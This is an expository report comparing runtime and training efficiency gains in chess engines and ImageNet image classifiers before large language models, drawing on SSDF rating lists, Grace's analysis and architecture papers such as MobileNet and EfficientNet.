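# Runtime efficiency gains in chess engines and vision models before large language models

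## Running cost and training cost: what each measures and why they are kept apart

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, and an image classifier is one that names what a photograph shows. Both are older than large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, and their records are long enough to show how much less computation newer software needs to do what older software already did. Chips also got faster over the same years, so to measure the software's contribution alone, one has to either run old and new programs on the same machine or count the arithmetic operations each performs.

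A chess engine or vision model uses computation when it is built and again each time it is used. Runtime efficiency, often called inference efficiency, is how little computation a finished system needs to do its task once at a given level of performance. If an update lets a phone sort photographs by subject just as reliably with a tenth of the arithmetic, runtime efficiency has risen tenfold and the battery lasts longer. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to produce a system that reaches a given level of performance. A seed company might train a program to recognise plant diseases from thousands of pictures of leaves. If a new method reaches the same accuracy in one day instead of ten on the same machines, training efficiency has risen tenfold, though the finished program may need as much arithmetic per leaf as before.

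Whether running cost or training cost deserves more attention depends on the purpose. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) examine running costs because developers train a network once and users then run it many times. They cite an estimate that running accounts for up to 90% of the total cost. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) concentrated on training because they cared more about which systems are possible to produce than about their running costs.

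The question is whether running efficiency or training efficiency improved faster in the years before large language models. The answer determines whether that record can help predict how fast AI software would improve if hardware stayed the same.

### Holding performance fixed

New software tends to perform better and use more computation, so it is hard to judge efficiency from a list of record results. Percentages also mislead. Hernandez and Brown point out that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five percentage points, but the first removes nearly all the remaining errors and the second a little under half.

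The idea of comparing software at a fixed performance level comes from older computer science. Two programs that sort the same list produce the same result, so a programmer can rank them by the number of steps they take. Image classifiers and chess engines do not give perfect answers, but a researcher can choose a fixed performance level, such as a certain accuracy or strength of play, and work out how much computation each generation of software needs to reach it. The efficiency factor is the old computation divided by the new, so 8x means the newer software needs one eighth as much.

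Factors from different periods do not compare directly. Researchers therefore convert them into a doubling time, the time in which efficiency doubles:

doubling time = period × ln 2 ÷ ln(efficiency factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If software becomes 10x more efficient in 5 years, the doubling time is 60 × ln 2 / ln 10 = 60 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 18 months. The result is fairly insensitive to errors in the factor. If the true gain were 20x, the doubling time would fall only to 14 months, rather than halving to 9. It is more sensitive to errors in the dates, because an extra year in the period raises the 18 months to nearly 22. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it gives a doubling time for any two points even if all the progress between them came in a single jump.

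The method can measure the fall in compute needed for a given performance level only after some system has reached that level, so it leaves out the ideas that first made the level attainable. Hernandez and Brown believe that their own measurements understate progress for this reason. Gains may also be understated because a new network built for high accuracy may be larger than an old, modest target requires. A smaller version designed for that target would show a bigger gain.

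### Strength and computation in chess

Chess has a ready-made scale of performance. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result of a match. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

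Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76 and 400 gives 0.91. The formula can also estimate a rating difference from a score, so a player who takes 60% of the points in a long match is probably about 70 points stronger. Only rating differences are meaningful, and a rating of 2,800 in one pool of players cannot be compared with a rating of 2,800 in another unless the two pools have had opponents in common.

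A chess engine chooses its move by search and evaluation. Search starts from the position on the board and tries the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. These positions form a branching tree, and each one the engine examines is called a node. The tree grows too fast to follow to the end of the game, so at some depth the engine stops and applies an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number for how well one side stands. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. Programmers may write the evaluation function by hand, as a list of rules about material, pawns and king safety, or train a neural network to do it. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a standard speed test for processors, covers both kinds in its description of Stockfish, a leading free engine.

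Better software can save computation in three ways. Smarter pruning skips branches that could not change the decision, a better evaluation extracts more information from each position, and more efficient code processes each position in less time. Within one engine, the usual measure of computation is nodes per move, which is speed in nodes per second multiplied by thinking time. Speeds vary widely. *Interpretation Engine Window*, a help page for ChessBase's chess software, describes one engine running at about 2.3 million nodes per second and another, on rented machines, at 121 million.

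Node counts are hard to compare between engines, however, because programmers count nodes differently. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, some add one to the counter when the search routine starts, some when the evaluation runs, and some when the program makes a move on its internal board, so the totals differ. The time per node can also change between versions of the same engine. Suppose a new version needs a tenth of the nodes to play as well as the old one, but its slower evaluation doubles the time per node. The efficiency factor is 10x in nodes but 5x in running time, which is what matters to a user.

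Testers can compare the running cost of two chess engines at a fixed performance level. They give the weaker engine more time, or more nodes, until the two score equally over a long match. The ratio of the two allowances is the efficiency factor, and no outside rating is needed. Training cost is harder to measure in chess. An engine with a hand-written evaluation has no training run in the sense that a neural network does. Producing one mostly takes programmers' work and test games, so the older chess record covers running cost.

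### Accuracy and computation in image classifiers

The image classifiers in this report are neural networks, each a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. A forward pass is one complete calculation, from the pixels at the first layer to a score for every possible label at the last. It normally classifies one picture, so a classifier's running cost is the cost of one forward pass.

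The usual test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 possible labels in its standard version. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest, so a network that confuses two similar dog breeds can still count as correct. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks, has a top-1 accuracy of about 56.5% in the data that Desislavov and colleagues collected, and a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% in the version that Hernandez and Brown trained. Hernandez and Brown use that 79.1%, which they call the AlexNet level, as the fixed performance level in their main comparison.

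A model's published accuracy may have taken more computation than the paper reports. To classify one photograph, AlexNet's developers ran the network on ten overlapping crops of it and averaged the predictions. This raises accuracy but takes ten times the computation, and papers usually report the computation for only a single forward pass. Desislavov and colleagues therefore use only accuracy figures measured with one crop. They also match each computation figure to the image resolution used, because the same network does more arithmetic on a higher-resolution image.

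The unit of that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) Nearly all the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Chip makers count each multiply-add as two operations, as do Desislavov and colleagues, but computer vision papers generally count it as one. AlexNet's forward pass takes 1.42 billion operations by the first convention and 0.71 billion by the second. Either convention works if the whole comparison uses it. Mixing them doubles or halves the efficiency factor, which can turn a true doubling time of 18 months into 14 or 26.

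Hernandez and Brown calculate training computation by multiplying the FLOPs per training image, the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set), and the number of epochs the network needs to reach the target accuracy. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, because the program must also work backwards through the layers to correct the weights. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a common recipe runs for 90 epochs. Training a network this way takes about as much computation as running it on 350 million images.

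Running and training efficiency can improve together or separately. Reducing the compute in a forward pass reduces the compute needed to run a network and, other things equal, to train it. Learning in fewer epochs reduces only the training compute. Designers can also trade one saving for the other, for instance by training a smaller network for longer so that it reaches the target, and any comparison of the two records has to account for this trade-off.

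Counting operations excludes the effect of better hardware, but it also leaves out some software improvements. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that their count omits gains from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier, some of which come from software. Operation counts are also an imperfect measure of electricity use. Desislavov and colleagues cite evidence that the two are closely related within one family of networks and less closely related across families. A cost in dollars would reflect all of these factors, but it would also reflect better chips and cheaper cloud services, so the total would not show how much of the gain came from software.

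### What each gain buys on fixed hardware

The distinction matters most in takeoff models, which quantify how fast AI would improve once AI systems do AI research. Some of these models hold the stock of chips constant to test whether better software alone could sustain progress. The number of AI systems doing research at once is then the operations per second the chips can perform, divided by the operations per second each copy needs. Halving the operations each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run.

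*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a toy example of a loop in which research reduces the computation needed to run AI researchers, allowing more of them to do research. A single AI researcher uses all the available hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computation that a researcher needs. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. Whether the next halving comes sooner or later than the first depends on how much harder it is to find, which modellers express as the returns to research effort.

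Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading AI system would be enough to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended. Doubling the number of copies might not double the pace of discovery, because experiments need chips too. If the hardware is fixed, more AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, although better software may reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

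Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two ways to use a twofold gain in training efficiency. The developer can use the usual amount of computation to get a more capable system, or half as much to get an equally capable one, in half the time if the work divides well among many chips. Neither option by itself lets more copies of the system run. The first may reduce their number, because a more capable system is often larger and each copy then takes up more of the hardware. A better training method also helps only after another training run, which took about three months for leading systems in early 2025, whereas some runtime gains, such as quantization (storing a network's numbers with fewer digits), apply to a finished system almost at once.

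Modellers who want to follow efficiency gains in both training and running AI systems have to track how chips are divided between the two. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, simulates this division along with other quantities. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress by the training computation needed for a given capability. It mentions reductions in the computation needed to run a model only as another kind of progress. Most of the studies that Forethought collected also measure training. A model of how many AI researchers could run on a fixed stock of chips needs the runtime figure instead, and chess offers the longer history of it.

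## 1984 to 2013: chess ratings and the first attempts to separate programs from hardware

Volunteers of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish name) published a rating list from 1984 to 2023, the longest continuous record of the strength of chess programs. Many estimates of progress in chess software start from this list. But it gives ratings rather than amounts of computation, and its testers moved to faster machines every few years. Anyone using it to estimate a runtime efficiency gain must first work out how much of the rise in ratings came from the machines.

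### The Swedish list and its machines

Göran Grottling, a newspaper journalist, told Mally (1990) in *Interview mit dem Interviewer* that he calculated the first list over many evenings with paper, pencil and a pocket calculator. The association's magazine had printed results of games between chess computers for years, and he used Arpad Elo's tables to convert those scores into rating differences. Members tested the machines at home. By 1990 they were playing 300 to 400 games a month, and about ten people supplied some 90% of the results. They tested each new machine against as many opponents as they could arrange, playing at least 20 games against each at the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours.

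To tie the list to human ratings, the association also played computers against people, and it lowered the whole list several times, including by about 70 points in 1989 and 100 in 2000, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Grottling thought that the first list might have started too high, or that people had since learned how to play against computers. Because of these corrections, ratings published years apart can't be compared directly. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) avoids this problem by rating old and new entries together, using 148,673 games. Each of its 377 entries is a program on a particular machine. Many programs appear on both an old machine and its successor, so the list also shows how much a change of hardware affected a program's rating.

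The top-rated machine in 1984 was a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor. Later leaders ran on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995, a 200 MHz Pentium in 1997, a 450 MHz AMD K6-2 in 1999 and a 1.2 GHz Athlon in 2001. Over these years the top rating rose in a nearly straight line. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. Better programs raised the top rating, but so did each new machine, even when the program stayed the same.

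From 2001 to 2007, every year-end leader ran on the same type of Athlon computer. In the 2019 edition, Chess Tiger 14, the leader of 2001, is rated 2716 on that machine, and Rybka 2.3.1, the leader of 2007, is rated 2922. Software alone therefore added 206 points in six years, or about 34 a year.

### The jump of 2008

Deep Rybka 3 led at the end of 2008 with a rating of 3194 in the 2019 edition, 272 points above the leader a year earlier. AI Impacts counts this jump as four years of progress at once. The SSDF had also changed its hardware. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) notes that the new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Two other rating lists rose sharply at about the same time without changing hardware, so Grace concluded that the new program and the new machines had each produced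 a large jump.

The 2019 edition also rates Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, at 3071, which makes it possible to separate the effects of program and hardware. Replacing the program on the old machine added 149 points, and moving the new program to the new machine added another 123. (Each rating has a margin of error of 20 to 36 points, so the split is approximate.) Unchanged programs gained about as much from the new machine, with Naum 4 rising by 125 points and Deep Fritz 8 by 119. Attributing the whole jump to better programs would therefore overstate their progress by more than 80%. Still, over half of the jump came from a better program, so a comment under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online post about engines on reduced computing power, goes too far in calling the jump an artefact of the Swedish list.

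### Belle and the price of an extra move

Most of the record does not separate gains due to programs from gains due to hardware. Removing the hardware's contribution requires knowing how much playing strength a faster machine adds. The early evidence on this came from Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories.

Thompson played Belle against itself with the two sides searching to different depths and everything else equal, so any difference in results came from the search. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 Elo for each extra ply (one move by one side), but that a follow-up experiment with Condon found smaller gains beyond depth seven. According to Grace, the slowdown began at around 2,000 Elo, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. Condon and Thompson observed that ratings in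 the deeper range grew more slowly than the simple rule predicted, and they left any major conclusion to their readers.

An Elo gain per ply of search depth can be converted into a gain per doubling of speed. Grace uses Levy and Newborn's 1991 estimate that an engine needs to be six times faster to search one ply deeper. A sixfold speed-up is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 Elo per ply is about 77 Elo per doubling. Grottling's testers at the SSDF had meanwhile reached a similar figure by a different method. He told Mally that people had long assumed 100 points per doubling, based on the Belle games, but that the SSDF thought 70 to 80 was closer. Nine programs that the SSDF had tested at two speeds gave an average of 88 points per doubling.

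Anyone planning to spend money on chess hardware needed to know whether the gains would keep flattening. Regan describes two opposite forecasts published in 1990. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in any foreseeable time. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who were building the machine that became Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3,400 from a search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines searched much deeper. Belle's experiments stopped at nine plies, so they could not show which forecast was right. Ratings can also rise more slowly with each ply without ever levelling off, and a commenter under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* suspects that practitioners confused slowing gains with a plateau.

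### Deep Blue's special hardware

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, largely because of its special hardware. Regan explains that the strongest machines from Belle to Deep Blue performed board operations, such as finding the legal moves, directly in circuits and did many of them at once. An ordinary processor had to run them as a program. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts of 1990.

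Regan also estimates the quality of play in famous matches by comparing the moves with the choices of a strong modern engine. The estimated rating is 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue's 1997 games and 3055 ± 140 for the commercial program Deep Fritz in its drawn 2002 match against Vladimir Kramnik. The margins are too wide to establish which played better, but within about five years of Deep Blue's match, programs on hardware that anyone could buy had reached championship quality. Faster PCs and better programs both contributed, but the match results alone are not enough to separate their effects.

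Deep Blue distorts longer histories of computer chess but not the figures above, because it never appeared on the Swedish SSDF list. One chart that Grace reprints, compiled by Luke Muehlhauser in 2011, runs from the programs of the 1960s through the supercomputer program Cray Blitz and Deep Blue to the home-computer programs on the SSDF list. The slope of such a curve depends partly on how much money somebody spent on a computer in each period.

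### Grace's subtraction

Katja Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how fast AI might improve once progress depended on algorithms, so she studied fields with long records, including chess. She subtracted the approximate contribution of hardware from the total progress in each field and credited the rest to software.

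Grace finds that the total gain for chess programs was about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and the SSDF leaders gained at that rate between 1985 and 2007. Her evidence on how much a hardware doubling adds is scattered. The SSDF's change of machines in 2008 raised ratings by 120 points on average. Comparisons of Rybka versions on another list suggested 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 for the move to 64-bit software, which left between 0 and 30 for the doubling of processor speed. According to forum folklore, doubling the speed added 60 points and doubling the number of processors added 40.

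The third step is to multiply the value of a doubling in hardware speed by the number of doublings a year, and the last is to subtract the product from the 50 points gained each year. Grace does not do this calculation for chess with a single set of numbers, but if hardware speed doubled every two years and each doubling was worth the folklore figure of 60 points, then hardware supplied 30 of the 50 points a year and software the other 20, or 67% as much as hardware. Since 20 points is a third of the gain from a doubling of speed, the software improvements were equivalent to doubling the machine's speed every three years.

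The answer changes a great deal with the assumed value of a doubling:

| Elo per hardware doubling | Hardware, Elo a year | Software, Elo a year | Software gain as share of hardware gain | Doubling time of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 233% | 10 months |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 150% | 16 months |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 2 years |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 3 years |
| 70 | 35 | 15 | 43% | 4 years 8 months |
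| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0% | no gain |

Every value in the first column has had some support. A forum post signed Kai, in *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, estimated that doubling thinking time added around 70 points and predicted that the gain would fall to 50 by 2017. The old Belle figure of 100 implies no software progress. Levy and Newborn came close to that position when they matched each ply gained from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 to a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace rejects this as implausible because it would mean that a decade of programming had achieved roughly nothing. She cites Rybka 4.1, which was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

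The rate of hardware improvement matters as much. If speed doubled every 18 months instead of every two years, the folklore figure of 60 points per doubling implies that hardware added 40 points a year and software only 10.

The SSDF list provides a check that needs neither assumption. Between 1995 and 2007 the testers changed their standard machine three times, and each time they rated some programs on both the old and the new one. In Sandin and Haworth's edition, the average gains from the three changes are 80 points (five programs), 68 points (another five) and 90 points (thirteen), for a total of 238. The top rating rose by 615 points over the same period, which leaves 377 points for software, about 1.6 times the hardware gain.

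This is well above Grace's range, and the main reason seems to be the machines. Grace's method often has to assume that programs ran on state-of-the-art hardware, while the Swedish volunteers used the machines they had. The clock speed of their standard machine rose about 13-fold in those twelve years, compared with 64-fold if it had doubled every two years. Measured by clock speed, each doubling was worth about 64 points, close to the folklore figure, and software efficiency doubled about every two years. Newer chips also do more work per clock cycle, so a doubling of actual speed was probably worth fewer points, and the software gain was probably equivalent to a larger multiple of speed.

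Grace concludes only that the noisy chess estimates are consistent with hardware accounting for about half of all progress. Across the six fields she studied, software gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats that range "with low confidence" and notes that the evidence behind it dates from 2013.

Grace also warns that the fields she studied may overstate progress. People tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer ones that users care about. She therefore advises readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, and to trust competitions planned in advance over examples chosen afterwards. The SSDF began its chess rating list long before anyone knew the outcome, so the list wasn't chosen because it showed fast progress. Chess is more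 exposed to the measurement bias, because few fields have given programmers so precise a score to improve.

### The dispute on TalkChess

Subtraction also assumes that a rating gain divides cleanly into a hardware part and a software part. Chess programmers had already argued about this in 2008 in *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on the programmers' forum TalkChess. Some participants thought that a group of search techniques helped only once machines were fast enough to search deeply. Asked whether the improvement from these techniques belonged to the hardware or the software, a user named michiguel answered "Neither!" and called it a synergistic effect.

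The thread began when Robert Hyatt, the author of Cray Blitz and its successor Crafty, remarked that rising ratings were due mostly to hardware. He cited his program's search speed, which rose from about one position a second in 1970 to about 1,000 on a Cray supercomputer in 1980 and 20 million on an eight-core machine by 2008. He estimated that the gain since 1980 was worth about six extra plies. At Belle's early rate of 200 points per ply, that would be 1,200 points, though by then programs were searching well past the depth at which Belle's gains had begun to shrink.

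He also asked his opponents to name software advances since 1995 that could compete with the gains from hardware. Most programmers would choose null-move pruning and late move reductions. Null-move pruning gives the opponent a free extra move and abandons a line if the position still looks winning, while late move reductions search unpromising-looking moves less deeply. Hyatt had switched off several smaller techniques in Crafty and found that each added little. A programmer posting as Don added that modern programs would be hundreds of rating points weaker on old machines, and that someone sent back in time with today's knowledge could gain no more than a couple of years of faster hardware would bring.

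On the other side, Charles Roberson pointed to the branching factor, the factor by which the search grows with each extra ply. It had fallen from about 4 in the early 1990s to 2, which makes a 20-ply search 2^20, or about a million, times smaller. Uri Blass agreed with Roberson's conclusion but rejected this argument for it. He said that a program that prunes more also plays worse at the same depth, so the two 20-ply searches are not equally good.

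Blass preferred match results. The SSDF had played Rybka 3 on the old single-core Athlon against two strong rivals on the new four-core machine, and the scores were 20–19 and 20–20. He inferred that software had improved by more than 10 to 1 in three years and did not believe hardware had. Forty games leave an uncertainty of more than 80 rating points either way, but the ratings in the 2019 edition, which draw on many more games, also rank Rybka on the Athlon at least as high as both rivals. Blass also warned that Hyatt's tests could show only what had helped Crafty, which might have missed improvements that other programmers had found. Many small improvements could add up.

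The two sides were partly talking about different periods. Hyatt's argument drew on almost four decades, in which hardware had become millions of times faster, while Blass's strongest evidence covered 2005 to 2008, when Rybka was increasing its lead over other programs. To settle the question for the years since 2000, Blass proposed a match between Rybka 3 on a computer from 2000 and any program from 2000 or earlier on a computer from 2008.

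The 2019 edition contains a comparison close to the one Blass wanted. Shredder 8, the leading program of 2004, is rated 2889 on the 2008 machine, while Deep Rybka 3 is rated 3071 on the 2001 Athlon. That difference implies an expected score of about 74% for the newer program on the older computer. The comparison supports Blass's view for the 2000s but doesn't settle the question for earlier decades.

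Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. Software efficiency had therefore risen more than fiftyfold in a decade, doubling in under 21 months on average. Because the win set only a lower limit on the gain, testers played matches at adjusted handicaps between 2020 and 2022 to find out how much larger it was.

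## 2012 to 2019: how image classifiers came to need less computation per image

The chess estimates rest on assumptions about how much playing strength a faster machine adds, but image classifiers can be compared without such assumptions by counting the operations in one forward pass. Anyone who knows a network's layers can make this count, which is the same on every chip, and see which part of the design produced a saving. From 2012 to 2019, much of the saving came from redesigning convolutional layers, which do most of the arithmetic in these networks, to use fewer operations.

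### What a convolution costs

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of square grids of numbers called channels. At the first layer, the channels hold the pixels' red, green and blue values. Deeper in the network, each channel records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. The layer slides a small window, often three positions wide and three high, across the grids. At each place, it multiplies every number under the window, in every channel, by a weight and adds up the products. The sum becomes one number in one output channel. The layer repeats this with different weights for each output channel.

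If the window is K positions wide, the grid is F positions wide, and the layer has M input channels and N output channels, then

cost = K² × M × N × F² multiply-adds.

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, work this out for a layer with a 3 × 3 window, a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels in and out. It takes 9 × 512 × 512 × 196, or 462 million multiply-adds, about two-thirds of what AlexNet needs for a whole picture. (Figures from Desislavov and colleagues count each multiply-add twice.)

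### GoogLeNet's bottlenecks

GoogLeNet won the ImageNet competition in 2014. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed it with a budget of 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image so that it would be practical for real use (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014). Its building block runs convolutions with 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 windows side by side. The larger windows need a lot of computation when there are many input channels, so a 1 × 1 convolution, called a bottleneck, first combines the channels at each position into a smaller number.

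The first such block receives 192 channels on a 28 × 28 grid and produces 32 channels with its 5 × 5 window. Applying the window directly would take 25 × 192 × 32 × 784, or 120 million, multiply-adds. GoogLeNet instead reduces the 192 channels to 16, which takes 2.4 million, and applies the window to those 16, which takes another 10 million. The total is 12.4 million, about a tenth as many. The saving is smaller for the 3 × 3 window, because the reduction before it only halves the number of channels. The whole block takes 128 million multiply-adds, compared with about 308 million without the two reductions.

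The compression reduces accuracy only slightly because neighbouring positions in a picture contain much the same information. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives this explanation and attributes much of GoogLeNet's original gain to bottlenecks.

GoogLeNet uses about twice AlexNet's computation, so it did not reduce the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, but it did reduce the computation needed for higher accuracy. In the data of Desislavov and colleagues, it reaches 69.8% top-1 accuracy with a tenth of the operations that VGG-16, published in the same month, needs for 71.6%. Szegedy and colleagues claimed more modestly that careful manual design could make networks like GoogLeNet two to three times faster than others of similar performance.

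### MobileNet's two-step convolution

A standard convolution looks for patterns across the window and combines the channels in a single step. MobileNet, which Google researchers designed for phones, does the two jobs separately. A depthwise convolution applies one window to each channel without mixing channels, at a cost of K² × M × F². A pointwise convolution, which has a 1 × 1 window, then mixes the channels, at a cost of M × N × F². Together they form a depthwise separable convolution. Dividing its cost by that of the standard version gives

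(K² × M × F² + M × N × F²) ÷ (K² × M × N × F²) = 1/N + 1/K².

In the 512-channel layer, the depthwise step takes 0.9 million multiply-adds and the pointwise step takes 51.4 million. The total is 52.3 million instead of 462 million, an 8.8-fold reduction. With hundreds of output channels, 1/N is tiny, so the reduction with a 3 × 3 window is always slightly less than 9-fold.

A separable convolution layer needs less computation than a standard one but is less flexible, because it applies only one window pattern to each input channel. Howard and colleagues trained the same network, MobileNet, with both kinds of layer. The standard version reached 71.7% accuracy with 4,866 million multiply-adds, and the separable version reached 70.6% with 569 million. Earlier networks had already used separable convolutions, but MobileNet was built almost entirely from them.

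MobileNet also has two settings for shrinking the network further, both of which reduce accuracy. Keeping three-quarters of the channels reduces the example layer to 29.6 million multiply-adds, and also lowering the image resolution so that the grid is 10 × 10 reduces it to 15.1 million. With only a quarter of its channels, MobileNet needs 41 million multiply-adds but reaches 50.6% accuracy, well below AlexNet.

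### ShuffleNet's groups

Pointwise convolutions account for 95% of MobileNet's multiply-adds, so they were the obvious next place to reduce computation. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) divided the channels into groups and computed each output channel only from inputs in its own group. With four groups, a pointwise step needs a quarter as many multiply-adds, which in the example layer means 12.8 million instead of 51.4 million.

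Several grouped layers in a row would act like separate small networks, with no information passing between groups. ShuffleNet therefore reorders the channels after a grouped layer so that each group in the next layer receives channels from every group in the previous one. The reordering involves no multiplication. In a version with eight groups and about 38 million multiply-adds, leaving out the reordering raised the error rate from 42.3% to 48.1%.

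Zhang and colleagues used the saved computation to add more channels. At 38 million multiply-adds, the last stage has 576 channels in ShuffleNet and 192 in a network built from the older ResNet blocks. ShuffleNet's best accuracy with that amount of computation was 58.4%, compared with 51.2% for the ResNet blocks. In their comparison, AlexNet scores 57.2% and uses 720 million multiply-adds.

### EfficientNet's joint scaling

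ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, became a common standard for higher accuracy. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports that ResNet-50 reaches 76.0% accuracy with 4.1 billion multiply-adds, while the paper's smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, reaches 77.1% with 0.39 billion. Tan and Le found EfficientNet-B0 by automated search, in which a program tries many designs and scores each on both accuracy and number of operations.

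Tan and Le then asked how best to enlarge a network when more computation is available. A designer can add layers (depth), add channels to each layer (width) or use sharper pictures (resolution). If d, w and r are the factors by which these grow, computation grows in proportion to

d × w² × r².

Computation grows with the square of width because widening a layer increases both its input and output channels, and with the square of resolution because a grid has two sides. (Desislavov and colleagues print this relation as a sum rather than a product, which appears to be a mistake.) Designers had usually enlarged one dimension at a time. Tan and Le enlarged all three together, multiplying depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15 at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. When they enlarged B0 to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds, increasing only depth, width or resolution gave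 about 79% accuracy, while increasing all three gave 81.1%.

B0 is the unscaled starting point, so joint scaling cannot explain why it beats ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 enlarged by joint scaling reached 78.8% accuracy with 16.7 billion multiply-adds, and EfficientNet-B1 does slightly better with 0.70 billion. Most of the saving at this accuracy therefore came from the base design and its training. Tan and Le credit better training settings with part of the gain, so architecture does not account for all of the reduction in computation.

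### Higher accuracy at AlexNet's cost

To see how these designs changed the field, Desislavov and colleagues collected accuracy and computation figures for image classifiers published from 2012 to 2021. They chose networks that were widely cited or among the most accurate of their year. They took the figures from the original papers and code where possible, and otherwise from later papers and public databases. When none of these sources provided a figure, they used a program to count the network's operations.

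One of their tables lists networks that use roughly as much computation as AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Billion operations per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.42 | 56.5% |
| ZFNet | 2013 | 2.34 | 60.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 1.14 | 70.6% |
| MobileNetV2 1.4 | 2018 | 1.18 | 74.7% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 79.1% |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 81.5% |

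In seven years, accuracy at AlexNet's level of computation per image rose from 56.5% to 79.1%, so the error rate fell by more than half. The last entry uses the same computation per image as EfficientNet-B1, but its developers raised its accuracy by training it on additional images.

The table compares networks with roughly equal computation rather than equal accuracy, so it doesn't directly give an efficiency factor. That factor depends heavily on which older network is the baseline. MobileNet needs 2.6 times less computation than GoogLeNet but 27 times less than VGG-16, although all three have accuracies within two points of each other and both older networks date from September 2014. The larger factor is mostly due to VGG-16, which was already inefficient when it appeared. A fair comparison starts from the network that needed the least computation for similar accuracy at the time.

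Over the same years, the most accurate networks came to need far more computation per image. The most accurate network in 2021, a very large EfficientNet trained with a method called Meta Pseudo Labels, reached 90.2% accuracy with 1,040 billion operations per image, over 700 times as many as AlexNet. Desislavov and colleagues found that computation grew exponentially for each year's most accurate networks, but much more slowly across all the networks in their data.

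Both trends are possible because at any given time the last few points of accuracy take a lot of computation. Within the EfficientNet family, going from 77.1% to 84.3% takes about 95 times the computation. A better design reduces the computation needed at each level of accuracy, but a team trying to set a record will use up more than the saving by building a larger network. Networks of similar accuracy that need less computation tend to follow within a couple of years. SENet, for example, reached 82.7% in 2017 with 42 billion multiply-adds, and EfficientNet-B4 reached 82.9% in 2019 with 4.2 billion.

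### Counted and measured speed-ups

A network with a tenth of the operations rarely runs ten times faster, because chips also spend time fetching numbers from memory and are fastest when they can do many identical multiplications at once. Depthwise convolutions do little arithmetic for each number fetched. Szegedy and colleagues warned in 2014 that even a hundredfold cut in arithmetic might not make a network faster if the remaining operations used numbers scattered irregularly through memory.

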